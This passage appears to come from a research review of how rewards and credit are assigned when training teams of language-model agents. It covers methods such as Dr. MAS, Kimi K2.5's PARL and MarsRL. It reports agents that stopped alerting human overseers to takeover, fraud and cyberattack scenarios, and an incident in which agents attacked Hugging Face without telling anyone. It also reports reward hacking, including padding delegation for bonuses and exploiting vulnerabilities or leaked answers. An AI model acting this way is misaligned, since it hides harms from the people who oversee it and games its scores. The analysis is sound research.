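| ReMA | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 | 41.0 |
| Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| Division by turns restored | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 | 45.0 |
| No influence bonus | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
| No restart reward | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 | 47.2 |

Removing the influence bonus lowers accuracy slightly more than restoring the division by turns does, so the division is at most part of the problem. Without either repair, the team does worse on average than a single model trained with ordinary GRPO. The differences on AIME24 and AMC23 are based on very few problems (30 and 40). The comparison with ReMA is also uneven, because Dr. MAMR was first trained on examples of restarting written with GPT-4o. The table reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show which repair made the reasoning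 agent contribute again.

An influence bonus can reward a message for being influential even when it is wrong. In the ELLIPSE exchange, the meta-thinking agent's figure of 2,520 was wrong but very influential, because it determined the final answer. Unlike counterfactual credit, the bonus doesn't measure how the team's result would change if the message were different. The bonus also depends on what the agent wrote, so it isn't a harmless baseline.

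The small weight on the influence bonus limits the harm it can do. If a failed attempt has an outcome advantage of −1 and one of its messages is two standard deviations more influential than average, the message's total advantage is −0.8, so training still discourages it. But when every attempt at a question fails, the outcome advantage is zero. The influence bonus then determines most of the update and favours whichever wrong messages the other agent followed most closely. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. The overall gain in accuracy suggests that the bonus did not dominate training at a weight of 0.1, though it could with a larger weight or harder questions.

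They also tried having a separate model grade each turn, but training collapsed after about 30 steps. They blame reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the grader. However, their formula adds the grade to the ratio that tracks how far the model's probabilities have moved, not to the advantage as one would expect. The failure is therefore weak evidence against grading turns in general.

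### Dr. MAS: the same reward on a separate scale for each agent

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, kept the team reward and changed only how GRPO turns it into an advantage. One of their teams answers questions with the help of a search engine. A Verifier decides whether the team has enough information, then calls either a search agent or an answer agent. Instead of the average over all attempts, Dr. MAS uses the mean and standard deviation over the messages of the agent concerned:

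A = (R − mean for this agent) / (std for this agent)

The two differ because the agents are not equally active in every attempt. Suppose three of four attempts succeed, and the search agent writes one message in each success and three in the failure. The overall mean is 0.75, so standard GRPO gives its messages an advantage of +0.58 after a success and −1.73 after a failure. But only three of the search agent's six messages come from successes, so its own mean is 0.5, and using that mean changes the advantages to +1 and −1. The average squared advantage falls from 1.67 to 1, which makes the updates smaller and steadier.

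In one set-up with a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each of the three roles, standard GRPO led the team to stop calling the search agent. The team averaged 28.0% accuracy over seven sets of questions, compared with 43.8% with Dr. MAS and 42.1% for a single trained model. Using each agent's own mean with the common standard deviation gave 39.1%, and using the common mean with each agent's own standard deviation gave 42.9%, so most of the benefit came from correcting the standard deviation.

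Here an idle agent disappeared although the reward stayed the same, which is direct evidence that a team reward needn't produce one. But the search agent had been broken rather than free-riding. Its updates had grown until the software could no longer represent them as numbers, and a team may well do better without such an agent. The collapse also inflates the 15.2% relative improvement that Feng and colleagues report on search tasks, since the improvement averages about 5% across the other three set-ups. They say that Dr. MAS does not solve the problem of assigning credit across agents and turns.

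### Does a rising reward mean cooperation?

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* examines this question in teams playing simple video games. Small language models choose from a menu of actions, such as picking up an onion, and a conventional program works out the movements. All agents receive the team's score. In a cooking game, two cooks stand in separate halves of a kitchen, each with everything needed to make soup. Training raised deliveries from 0.2 to 6.8 soups per episode, but one cook chose to wait in 72% of its decisions, and the two never handed anything to each other.

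Every episode lasted 400 steps, so waiting could not end the game sooner. An agent can therefore become largely idle even without a bias towards short exchanges, although "idle" may be too strong a word here. The team delivered 6.8 soups, while the busy cook delivered 4 working alone and the waiting cook delivered 2. If those runs are comparable, removing the waiting cook would reduce the team's deliveries by nearly three soups.

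The waiting cook's partner could manage alone, and the team score did not reward sharing the work more evenly. A second kitchen used the same kind of reward, but the cooks had to cooperate because neither could make soup alone. The trained pair delivered 7.6 soups, and each cook on its own delivered none.

Counting each agent's own output can also make a useful agent look idle. In another game, apples grow only if someone keeps a river clean. With no instructions about roles, three of seven agents learned to eat apples and three learned to clean. The cleaners collected no apples, so a reward for apples collected would have given them nothing, even though the eaters depended on them.

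That division of labour appeared only when each agent had its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a common frozen model. The team of seven collected 93 apples per episode with separate adapters and 0.1 with a shared one. In the kitchen with two complete halves, sharing an adapter cut deliveries from 6.8 to 2.25. When agents shared an adapter, updates for different roles pulled the same weights in different directions and averaged out. Sharing made little difference in a third game, where every agent could do the same job. These comparisons come from a single training run of each design, though the gap in the apple game is very large.

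ReMA's agents also share their weights, which could have made it harder for the reasoning agent to keep a distinct role. The evidence on this is mixed. Role prompts make ReMA's agents easier to tell apart than the players in these games, and Wan and colleagues found that agents with shared weights learned noticeably faster than agents with separate weights on a small set of 133 problems. In Feng and colleagues' search team, standard GRPO collapsed with separate 7-billion-parameter models but reached 41.5% with shared weights. After Dr. MAS stabilized the updates, separate weights did slightly better than shared ones, at 43.8% against 42.5%.

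## Avalon-M1 in safety tests: refusing harm but reporting it less

A team reward can also change how a group deals with people outside it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of up to nine agents on one shared reward. A CEO agent hires specialists, and they coordinate on a message board. The specialists did not become idle, and the share of teams in which one planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% towards 60% during training. But in two of three safety tests, later versions of the model almost stopped telling humans about serious problems, although they still refused to take part in them.

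### Three oversight scenarios

Zarov and colleagues tested ten checkpoints (saved versions of the model) between training steps 50 and 200, running each scenario 30 times per checkpoint. They based the scenarios on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated over an improvised message board, attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face and alerted no human. According to Platformer, the evaluation group METR later searched the agents' transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human.

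In the takeover scenario, eight agents work under a human committee. They can revoke the committee's control, petition it, or file a concern with an independent inspector-general. In the whistleblowing scenario, engineers decide whether to sign a doctored safety report on a product that could catch fire, and can alert a regulator. In the cyberattack scenario, agents face an evaluation task they cannot solve. Confederates (agents playing a part for the experimenters) press them to attack a simulated model-hosting service to get credit for work nobody did. The agents can alert the team running the evaluation.

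| Scenario | Refusal at every checkpoint | Reports to humans at step 50 | Reports to humans later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | No agent revoked human control | 100% of runs | At most 7% from step 100 |
| Whistleblowing | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined the attack | 77% of runs | 20% at step 100, 0–3% from step 150, 0% from step 186 |

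The percentages count different things. A takeover run counts as reported if any of its eight agents files a concern. If each agent did so independently a third of the time, 96% of runs would count as reported, so the perfect score at step 50 doesn't show that most agents reported. The later figure of 7% is more informative because, under the same assumption, it would mean that only about 1% of agents reported. With 30 runs per checkpoint, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

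For most of training, the agents noticed the problem even when they stayed silent. Up to step 180, at least 97% of cyberattack runs contained an agent that considered alerting the evaluation team. In the takeover scenario, 88–98% of agents considered revoking the committee's control, but none did.

Steady refusal may be weaker evidence of unchanged values than it seems. An agent can refuse by not using a tool or not signing a form, but reporting takes an extra action. A model that had only become less inclined to act beyond its task would therefore also keep refusing and stop reporting. However, some agents gave reasons for refusing. One at step 170 listed the steps of the attack, wrote that they all broke the rules and added, "I will not be taking part."

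### Was the missing reward the cause?

Zarov and colleagues call the pattern organisational insularity. They hypothesise that agents stopped reporting to outsiders because nothing in training rewarded it, though they say their experiments do not isolate the cause.

The reward design is consistent with the drop in reporting to outsiders in the tests. The team's score was the total its agents earned on the task, minus penalties for faulty tool calls and for hiring too few specialists. The organisation's own tools let agents message each other and report to the CEO, but not contact a human overseer. Warnings inside the team could raise the score, however. In one betting task, for example, an analyst found that a colleague's model lost money, and the CEO halted trading. The share of organisations in which one member reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67% during training, so agents told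 each other about problems more often on these tasks.

But a missing reward doesn't by itself make a behaviour rarer. If agents never contact an overseer during training, no update acts directly on that behaviour, so any decline must come from something else they learned. One possible cause is the time limit on each training attempt, which rose from two hours to just over five. Time spent on anything that earned no points left less time for work that did. Training also reinforced useful messages to colleagues, which may have taught the model to handle every problem internally. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested directly yet.

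The whistleblowing result is harder to explain this way. Training never rewarded reporting to outsiders, yet reports to the regulator recovered from 38% or less at step 170 to 68% at step 190. The rates at steps 50 and 200 did not differ significantly. The mix of training tasks changed during the run, which might explain some of the movement, but that is a guess.

Reinforcement learning might also have caused the decline even if agents hadn't shared a reward, because training on any task score could make a model concentrate on what earns points. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 38,374 examples from another model, GLM-5.2. The reports at step 50 may partly reflect habits from that stage that would fade under any further training. The published safety results start at step 50, so they don't show how the model behaved before then.

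Differences between the three scenarios may also explain why reporting recovered in one and not in the others. They differ in who could be hurt, whom the agents can tell and what else the agents can do. Zarov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Agrawal and others, which found that single agents blow the whistle less often when the task is more complex or when they have other ways to respond.

In the cyberattack scenario, the step-150 model played the confederates in tests of steps 50 to 180. That model was not running when the researchers tested steps 186 to 200, so the checkpoint under test also played the confederates. This change can't explain the decline in reporting, which had already reached 0–3% with the original confederates. But it could explain why the share of runs in which any agent considered alerting the evaluation team fell to 90% at steps 186–190 and 70% at step 200, since that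 fall began when the confederates changed.

All of these checkpoints also come from one training run. Thirty attempts per checkpoint show how consistently each one behaves, but a second training run might produce different behavior.

### Which control runs would help

Zarov and colleagues lacked the computing power to train a matching single-agent model on the same tasks. After the Hugging Face incident, METR recommended a related kind of experiment, which The Decoder describes as removing parts of the training data to see how the resulting behaviour changes. For Avalon-M1, four more training runs would distinguish between most of the explanations.

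| Control run | What it would suggest if reporting did not fall |
|---|---|
| One agent alone on the same tasks | Training in a group caused the decline |
| The same organisation, with each agent trained only on the points it earned itself | Sharing the reward caused the decline |
| The same organisation and shared reward, with no deadline | Time pressure caused the decline |
| The same organisation, with some tasks that reward justified reports to outsiders | A reward for reporting can prevent the decline |

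The run with individual rewards looks feasible because the software already records which agent's action earned each point. The run that rewards reports would be the best test of a remedy. It would not test the cause well, because the reward might keep reporting up regardless of what had lowered it, so it would need a companion run in which agents can contact an outsider but earn nothing for doing so.

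Researchers could run some checks without new training: rewording the scenarios, restoring the original confederates and testing the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Zarov and colleagues plan to release the weights and environments, which would let others run these checks. No one appears to have published a reply or replication as of early December 2026.

### Cooperation when the payoffs are separate

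The same checkpoints also played games in which each agent had its own payoff. In a public-goods game, players choose how much of their money to put into a common pool, which grows and is then divided equally. On average, players contributed about half of their money at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half again by step 200. When the game included a round of punishment, contributions stayed at 94–97% across the checkpoints.

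The stag hunt shows a clearer trend. Eight players each choose between a stag, which pays off only if at least six choose it, and a hare, which guarantees a small reward. The share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the group's average number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of three. The agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed reward more often in their reasoning, but they did not use more explicitly selfish language. Such caution can be self-fulfilling. If the other seven players each choose stag independently 56% of the time, a player who chooses it succeeds only about a third of the time.

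In training, all agents received the same score, so an agent that helped a colleague also improved its own score. When payoffs are separate, helping the group can leave an agent worse off. Suppose eight players share a pool that grows by 60%. A player who contributes one token gets back 0.2 tokens and so loses 0.8, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. An agent should therefore contribute if it is scored on the group's total, but not if it is scored on its own money. Training on a shared score gives agents practice at maximizing the group's total but not their own payoff. Avalon-M1's agents also got little practice at trusting strangers, since they could read each other's full transcripts.

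Even so, the games don't show that training made the agents selfish. In another game, two teams could spend tokens to harm each other. The share of tokens used this way fell from 56% at step 50 to about 2% at steps 150–165, then rose to 10–12%. Agents kept more tokens for themselves and gave more to their own team. At every checkpoint, they put 1% or less into a pool that benefited everyone.

### Bystanders and whistleblowers

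Zarov and colleagues mention two comparisons from research on people. Near and Miceli, writing about whistleblowers in 1985, distinguished recognising wrongdoing from reporting it, which matches the agents that considered alerting someone but did not. Darley and Latané's 1968 work on bystanders concerns diffusion of responsibility, in which each witness is less likely to act because others could.

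Diffusion is a less certain explanation. The takeover scenario had eight agents at every checkpoint, so group size can't explain a change over time unless training made agents more sensitive to it. A test of this would compare one agent alone with one agent among eight, at the same checkpoint and with the same information.

Something closer to diffusion of responsibility appeared in another scenario, where eight crew members were running out of air and two had to leave and die so that the others could survive. Enough agents left in time in all 270 runs up to step 190. At step 200, two of the 30 runs ended in disaster. The crew drew lots, but most of those drawn refused to go and nobody volunteered. One of them had offered to leave "if the group thinks I should", but the group never decided. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but in these the agents did fail to act because each left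 the decision to the others.

### Could finer credit restore reporting?

Holmström's analysis of teams concerns the gap between what a member gains from its effort and what the team gains. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested how language models respond to that gap. An agent could keep a small reward for itself, or pay to find out which of a colleague's options was unsafe and then post a warning. Malenfant varied the agent's share of the resulting team reward. In a game with two agents, paying was worthwhile for the agent when:

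share > 0.35 + cost of finding out

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched close to this point, with average errors of 0.013 to 0.030. Fable 5, by contrast, paid in 97.9% of the cases where paying left it worse off, although it understood the payoffs perfectly.

Giving every member the full team reward closes this gap within the team, but not the gap between the team and everyone else. A report to a regulator might protect thousands of customers, but their safety isn't part of Avalon-M1's score.

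Counterfactual credit based on the same score would not close that gap either, just as it did not preserve the Thinker's warnings about corrupt data in the earlier example. Finer credit could even make reports disappear faster, because less noise would make it easier to detect the small loss in score from the time spent writing them.

In an apparent counterexample, Malenfant compared ways of rewriting a model's prompt without changing its weights. An optimiser that targeted only the game's score raised team success for the model Muse Spark 1.1 from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of agents paying for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompt took a shortcut by relying on a pattern in these games, where the most attractive option was always the unsafe one. Removing that pattern reduced success to 12.5%, and reversing it reduced success to zero.

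Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, uses pairs of cases that look identical but hide different dangers. It replays each case with and without the search for information and credits the search with the difference in score. Under CREDIT, all five models tested kept paying for information, even after the pattern changed. But a warning in this game protects a colleague whose choice counts towards the team's score, and the paired cases ensure that guessing fails. A report to a regulator doesn't affect Avalon-M1's score, so it would earn no credit under CREDIT.

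For training to favour reports, they have to count in the score. Suppose a justified report earns w, a false alarm costs v, writing the report costs c, and the agent's evidence gives a probability q that the problem is real. Reporting then pays when:

q · w − (1 − q) · v − c > 0

If w and v are both 0.1 and c is 0.02, agents gain by reporting when q is above 60%. With no penalty for false alarms, they gain whenever q is above 20%, and the overseer would receive many more unfounded reports. The designer also needs training tasks where they know whether a problem exists.

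Crediting agents individually becomes useful once reports are rewarded. Under a team reward, eight silent agents would receive the same bonus as the one that spoke up. Removing each agent in turn and checking whether the bonus disappears would identify the reporter. But if two agents file the same report, removing either one leaves the bonus in place, so neither gets any credit. Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding reports to outsiders.

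## Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: extra reward for dividing the work

Designers sometimes add points to the team's score to encourage a behaviour. Moonshot rewarded delegation this way when it trained Kimi K2.5. In the model's Agent Swarm mode, an orchestrator can create up to 100 subagents that search, download and read in parallel, making up to 1,500 tool calls between them. According to Kimi's launch post, nobody defines the subagents or the workflow in advance. The orchestrator therefore has to learn when to delegate, how many subagents to create and what to tell them.

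### Training the orchestrator alone

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls the method parallel-agent reinforcement learning, or PARL. Training updates only the orchestrator. The subagents run on frozen intermediate versions of the model. The orchestrator receives a subagent's reply as an observation, much as it would a search result. The algorithm makes the orchestrator's own text more or less likely and excludes everything the subagents wrote.

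Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the subagents: credit is ambiguous because the final answer doesn't show which subagents did their part well, and training is unstable because members that learn at the same time must keep adjusting to each other's changes. Its report doesn't compare this approach with joint training. Instability did break Feng and colleagues' search team, but Dr. MAS fixed it without freezing any agent.

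### Points for launching and finishing

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ · parallel + λ₂ · finish + result

"Result" is the team reward and scores the final answer. The orchestrator also has two role rewards, "parallel" for creating subagents and "finish" for the rate at which subagents complete their subtasks. Moonshot lowers the weights of these role rewards, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero over the course of training.

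The parallel term is meant to prevent serial collapse, Moonshot's name for an orchestrator doing everything itself. Suppose an orchestrator succeeds 70% of the time working alone. It could reach 80% by giving two subagents well-chosen subtasks, but early in training it writes poor instructions, and delegating succeeds only 60% of the time. Training on the result alone makes delegation rarer before the orchestrator has learned to do it well. The small planner in ReMA, which soon passed every problem on unchanged, seems to have got stuck in a similar way. A bonus of 0.2 for launching two subagents raises the average score for delegating from 0.6 to 0.8, above the 0.7 for working alone, so the orchestrator keeps practising delegation.

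The same bonus can reward the orchestrator for launching many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The finish term is meant to prevent this. The table continues the invented example after the orchestrator has learned to write good instructions. It is based on three assumptions: the parallel term is the share of the four available subagents that the orchestrator launches, both weights are 0.4, and an orchestrator working alone gets nothing from either term.

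| What the orchestrator does | Result only | With parallel term | With both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Launches two useful subagents, 90% finish | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| Launches four with vague tasks, 20% finish | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Launches four with trivial tasks, all finish | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.45 |

With only the parallel term, delegating vague or trivial tasks earns more reward than delegating useful ones. The finish term corrects this for vague tasks, because subagents rarely complete them. But it increases the advantage of trivial tasks, such as restating the question, because they are easier to finish than real ones and the completion rate doesn't measure whether a feasible task was worth doing.

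Fading both weights to zero removes the remaining incentive to create trivial subagents. If the weights fall together, the useful pair earns more reward than the four trivial subagents once the weights drop below 0.25. At zero, only the result counts, and the useful pair earns 0.15 more.

But fading the extra reward works only if the orchestrator still tries useful delegation by the time it fades. Like MAGRPO, K2.5's algorithm compares each attempt with the average for the same task. If 98% of attempts use trivial subagents and 2% use useful ones, about 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no useful delegation to learn from. Fading too late can leave the habit of using trivial subagents in place, and fading too early can bring back serial collapse. Moonshot has not published the weights of the reward terms, the fading schedule or a test with either term removed. Zhang's survey of team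 training concludes that the public material is not enough to reproduce the training.

### Counting the slowest path

Moonshot also limits how long an attempt can take, using a measure of delay instead of total work. It divides an attempt into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or launches a group of subagents in parallel, and the slowest subagent determines how long the stage lasts:

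critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + slowest subagent's steps)

If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the team takes 53 in total. Splitting the longest job into two jobs of 15 steps would reduce the count to 16. The measure is named after the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to happen one after another.

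Under this limit, launching more subagents helps only if it shortens the slowest branch. The limit removes one reason for useless delegation but doesn't penalise it. A fourth subagent that does five pointless steps leaves the count at 31, so the orchestrator can still collect the parallel bonus for it, and the operator still pays for those steps. *E³-Orch* (2026), which also trains an orchestrator with frozen workers, includes execution cost in the reward, so useless subagents should lower the score even when they cause no delay.

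Moonshot's training tasks and step limit also encouraged delegation, though the prompts did not include instructions to work in parallel. Many tasks required searching lots of independent sources or following several lines of reasoning, and were hard for one agent to finish within the limits on steps and tool calls. The published results therefore don't show how much the bonuses contributed.

### DeepSeek's bonus for collaboration

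DeepSeek trained a different kind of team for coding. In the Agent Team mode that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes, a lead agent creates named teammates that persist through the task. Each teammate starts with either no history or a copy of the lead's completed turns. All of them edit the same code, message each other and share a task list. The lead reviews and tests the combined work before answering.

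DeepSeek's reward combines the task result, a collaboration bonus and a latency penalty. The bonus encourages agents to delegate and to message each other. To calculate the penalty, DeepSeek builds a graph linking each event in an attempt to the events it had to wait for, then measures the longest path through it. It estimates the time for each piece of text from its token count, assuming fixed speeds, and adds the measured running time of tools. A busy server therefore affects the reward less than it would if DeepSeek timed the whole attempt.

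The graph can represent more complicated dependencies than K2.5's stages. Suppose the lead plans for one minute, one teammate works for ten minutes and another for four, and the lead combines their work in two minutes. If the teammates work in parallel, the longest path is 13 minutes. If the second can't start until it gets a message from the first, the longest path is 17 minutes. An unnecessary message doesn't lengthen the path if nobody waits for it, so the bonus could still encourage padding.

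A latency penalty can also discourage checking. The lead's final review is nearly always on the longest path, because the answer has to wait for it. If the penalty were 0.01 per minute, for example, a five-minute review would increase the expected reward only if it raised the chance of success by more than five percentage points. The review might also catch a security flaw that the tests miss, but the reward would not count that.

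DeepSeek gives no formula or weights for the bonus and the penalty. It doesn't explain how it counts collaboration, whether the bonus fades, or whether the teammates learn along with the lead. It also doesn't report results with either term removed.

DeepSeek's preliminary results favour teams. On 172 tasks from ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, 13.6% of team attempts and 12.8% of single-agent attempts scored at least 0.95 with a one-hour deadline. With eight hours, the figures were 30.0% and 20.4%. On FrontierSWE v2, another coding benchmark, teams scored 32.9% after 20 hours and single agents 28.2%. However, DeepSeek compared the best team set-ups it had found with the best single-agent ones available. It also gave both the same deadline rather than the same amount of computing, so teams could do more work in the time allowed.

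### Did the models game the bonuses?

K2.5's reward includes points for launching subagents and for finishing subtasks, and V4.1-Flash's reward includes points for delegating and communicating. Avalon-M1's penalty for hiring too few specialists creates a similar incentive. All three could lead to goal displacement.

There is little public evidence that models did so. Moonshot describes spurious parallelism as reward hacking that increases measures of parallel work "dramatically", which suggests that its researchers saw it. But the report includes no transcripts of it and doesn't give its frequency with or without the finish term. DeepSeek often saw agents hack rewards during training, for example by exploiting software vulnerabilities or finding leaked answers on servers that distribute software packages, but it does not connect any of these cases to the collaboration bonus.

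In Moonshot's training curves, accuracy rose along with parallelism, which is some evidence against severe goal displacement. Some subagents may still have been useless, because average accuracy can improve while waste grows. Blanking out individual subagents' reports would show how many were useless.

The finished swarm also did better than a single K2.5 agent. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, the swarm scored 78.4% and the single agent 60.6%. The single agent failed automatically whenever a task outgrew its context, the amount of text it can take in at once. When it could discard old material and continue, it scored 74.9%, which cut the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. On WideSearch, which tests broad information gathering, the swarm scored 79.0% to the single agent's 72.7% and reached given levels of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster. The largest other gain,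 from 41.6% to 58.3%, came on Moonshot's own benchmark, whose tasks were designed to reward parallel work.

Kimi K2.5 looked less impressive in an outside test, *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten models as orchestrators. K2.5 ran the most subagents at once on average, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time, with only a moderate number running in parallel. K2.5 also came ninth on accuracy in wide search, the kind of task Moonshot had trained it for, although it was among the better models at finding the causes of software failures and at a treasure-hunt game.

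That pattern is consistent with a habit of launching subagents that outlasted the bonus, but it doesn't show that the bonus caused it. Gao and colleagues didn't let orchestrators use tools or answer tasks themselves, so K2.5 could not choose to work alone. They also had no version of K2.5 trained without the bonus to compare it with. Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, ran nearly as many subagents in parallel and did much better on wide search.

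*When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that general-purpose multi-agent methods did worse than a single agent on two coding benchmarks. The study suggests that these methods split up steps that depended on each other and that the burden of coordination outweighed its benefits. On such tasks, not delegating may be the right choice for an orchestrator, and a bonus for launching subagents pushes it towards worse results for as long as the bonus lasts.

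### What freezing the subagents prevents and costs

Freezing the subagents prevents some failures that can arise when every agent learns. A subagent that returns a false summary in a successful attempt doesn't become more likely to do so again, because training doesn't change its weights. It also can't learn to leave the work to others, as ReMA's reasoning agent did, or to pad its reports for a judge. If a subagent still does nothing useful, the cause is its original abilities or the orchestrator's instructions.

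A smaller credit problem remains. When a subagent makes a mistake, training can penalise the orchestrator for a good instruction. When the final answer is right despite a false report, training reinforces the orchestrator's decision to rely on that report. One score also still covers all of the orchestrator's decisions in an attempt.

Frozen subagents also can't learn from the team's results how to work together better, for example by flagging doubtful sources or asking for missing context. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) instead uses LEAD-RL, which trains the main agent and its subagents together.

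The orchestrator may also adapt too closely to the subagents it trained with. If those subagents fail one search in five, sending two to each search cuts the chance that it fails from 20% to 4%, assuming their failures are independent. The orchestrator may therefore learn to send two every time. With better subagents that fail only one search in fifty, the second would rarely be needed. Moonshot changes the subagents during training, starting with small models for efficiency and moving to larger ones. That could make the orchestrator more adaptable, but Moonshot doesn't report a test of this. In SwarmBench the subagents were other companies' models, which might help explain K2.5's poor results there.

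### Later Kimi models

Moonshot has since made the swarm larger. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives a limit of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for Kimi K2.6, and still names PARL as the training method. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* summarizes the approach as "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach" and lists the same three rewards, for the final result, parallelism and completed subtasks. It describes serial collapse a little differently, as giving all the work to one subagent. An orchestrator that did this would still be delegating, so a bonus for launching subagents would discourage it only if the bonus depended on how many were launched.

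Less is public about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The launch post (Kimi, 2026) mentions a gravitational-wave analysis that used more than 20 subagents at once, but doesn't explain how the model learned to direct them. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* product page offers a K3 version and still credits PARL, without saying whether the reward has changed.

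## MarsRL: Solver, Verifier and Corrector each scored against the answer key

The bonuses for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reward agents for dividing the work, but a role reward can also check the content of what a member writes. At Tencent, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MarsRL*, trained a team of three roles on maths problems and scored each role separately against the answer key, with no team reward. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who developed MAGRPO.)

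### Solve, check, revise

MarsRL adapts a pipeline that involved no training. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) prompted existing models to write a proof, list its errors and revise it until it passed five separate checks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In an outside evaluation, the same model scored 31.6% when it picked the best of its 32 attempts.

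MarsRL turns these steps into roles. A Solver writes a solution, a Verifier reports any errors, and a Corrector uses the report to revise the solution. One model plays all three roles with different prompts. In training, the team takes at most five turns: Solver, Verifier, Corrector, Verifier, Corrector. It stops early if the Verifier finds no errors. After training, the checking and revising can go on longer. If no solution passes, the team submits the one the Verifier most often judged correct.

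The Solver writes eight solutions to each problem. The training program picks two of them, and the Verifier writes eight reports on each. GRPO can then compare reports on the same solution, so differences between solutions don't distort the comparison. The Corrector's outputs form groups in the same way.

Scoring each role against the key also saves time. A single output can run to 64,000 tokens, so five steps could produce 320,000. MarsRL can score each output as soon as it is complete and train on it without waiting for the later steps, whereas a team reward would be available only at the end.

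### The false-alarm argument

Liu and colleagues object to a team reward because it can give the Verifier full credit for a false alarm. This happens when the Solver is right and the Verifier wrongly reports an error, but the Corrector still ends with the right answer.

MarsRL scores the Solver and the Corrector on whether their own answers match the key, and the Verifier on whether its verdict is right. The table compares the two schemes for one round of checking, with 1 for a positive reward and 0 for a negative one.

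| Solver | Verifier | Corrector | Team reward for everyone | Solver's role reward | Verifier's role reward | Corrector's role reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Not needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Right | Objects | Right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Objects | Wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Accepts | Not called | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Wrong | Objects | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Objects | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

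A team reward also credits the Solver for a wrong answer that the Corrector repairs, and penalises the Verifier for catching an error that the Corrector fails to fix.

These cases show that a team reward is noisy, but not that it trains the Verifier to raise false alarms. Accepting a right solution always gets a team reward of 1, while objecting to it gets 1 only if the Corrector keeps the answer right. Suppose the Corrector does so 90% of the time, and half of the reports on a right solution object to it. The average team reward is then 0.95, so accepting has an advantage of +0.05 and a false alarm has an average advantage of −0.05. Under MarsRL's role reward, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, so it discourages false alarms ten times as strongly, before any division by the standard deviation. If the Corrector never spoiled a right answer, a false alarm would only take the team extra time,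 and a team reward would not discourage it at all.

The role reward is also useful while the Corrector is still bad at repairs. If only one repair in ten succeeds, a team reward credits the Verifier for only one in ten of the errors it catches.

### Showing the Verifier more mistakes

When the Solver is good, the Verifier has few errors to train on. If seven of eight solutions are right, two picked at random will include the wrong one only a quarter of the time, and a Verifier that approved every solution would be right 87.5% of the time.

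MarsRL's adaptive sampling therefore prioritizes giving the Verifier wrong solutions, when there are any, and giving the Corrector reports that rightly rejected a solution. Liu and colleagues compared this with random sampling and with an equal mix of good and bad outputs. Adaptive sampling scored highest on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, and the equal mix came second. Adaptive sampling also clearly improved the Verifier's error detection, including the share of wrong solutions it caught.

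This choice of examples may teach the Verifier to object too readily if it sees mostly wrong solutions, and the Corrector gets little practice at resisting false objections if most of the objections it sees are justified. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the trained Corrector makes a right answer wrong. But it must fix more answers than it spoils, because the trained team scores higher than its Solver alone.

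### How much of the gain comes from checking?

The main experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues tested it on AIME 2025 and a harder set called BeyondAIME, averaging 32 runs on each. They also trained one version only on the Solver's outputs and another only on the Verifier's and Corrector's.

| Roles trained | AIME 2025: Solver alone | AIME 2025: full team | BeyondAIME: Solver alone | BeyondAIME: full team |
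|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 85.6 | 64.9 | 63.3 |
| Solver | 89.5 | 90.8 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| Verifier and Corrector | 90.4 | 91.7 | 69.0 | 71.1 |
| All three | 91.1 | 93.3 | 70.2 | 73.8 |

Checking and revising made the results slightly worse before training, but after all three roles were trained, these steps added 2.2 points on AIME 2025 and 3.6 on BeyondAIME. The rest of the improvement over the original Solver, 4.6 and 5.3 points respectively, came from better first solutions. Checking and revising account for about a third of the total gain on AIME 2025 and two fifths on BeyondAIME. The 2.2 points on AIME 2025 amount to less than one problem out of 30.

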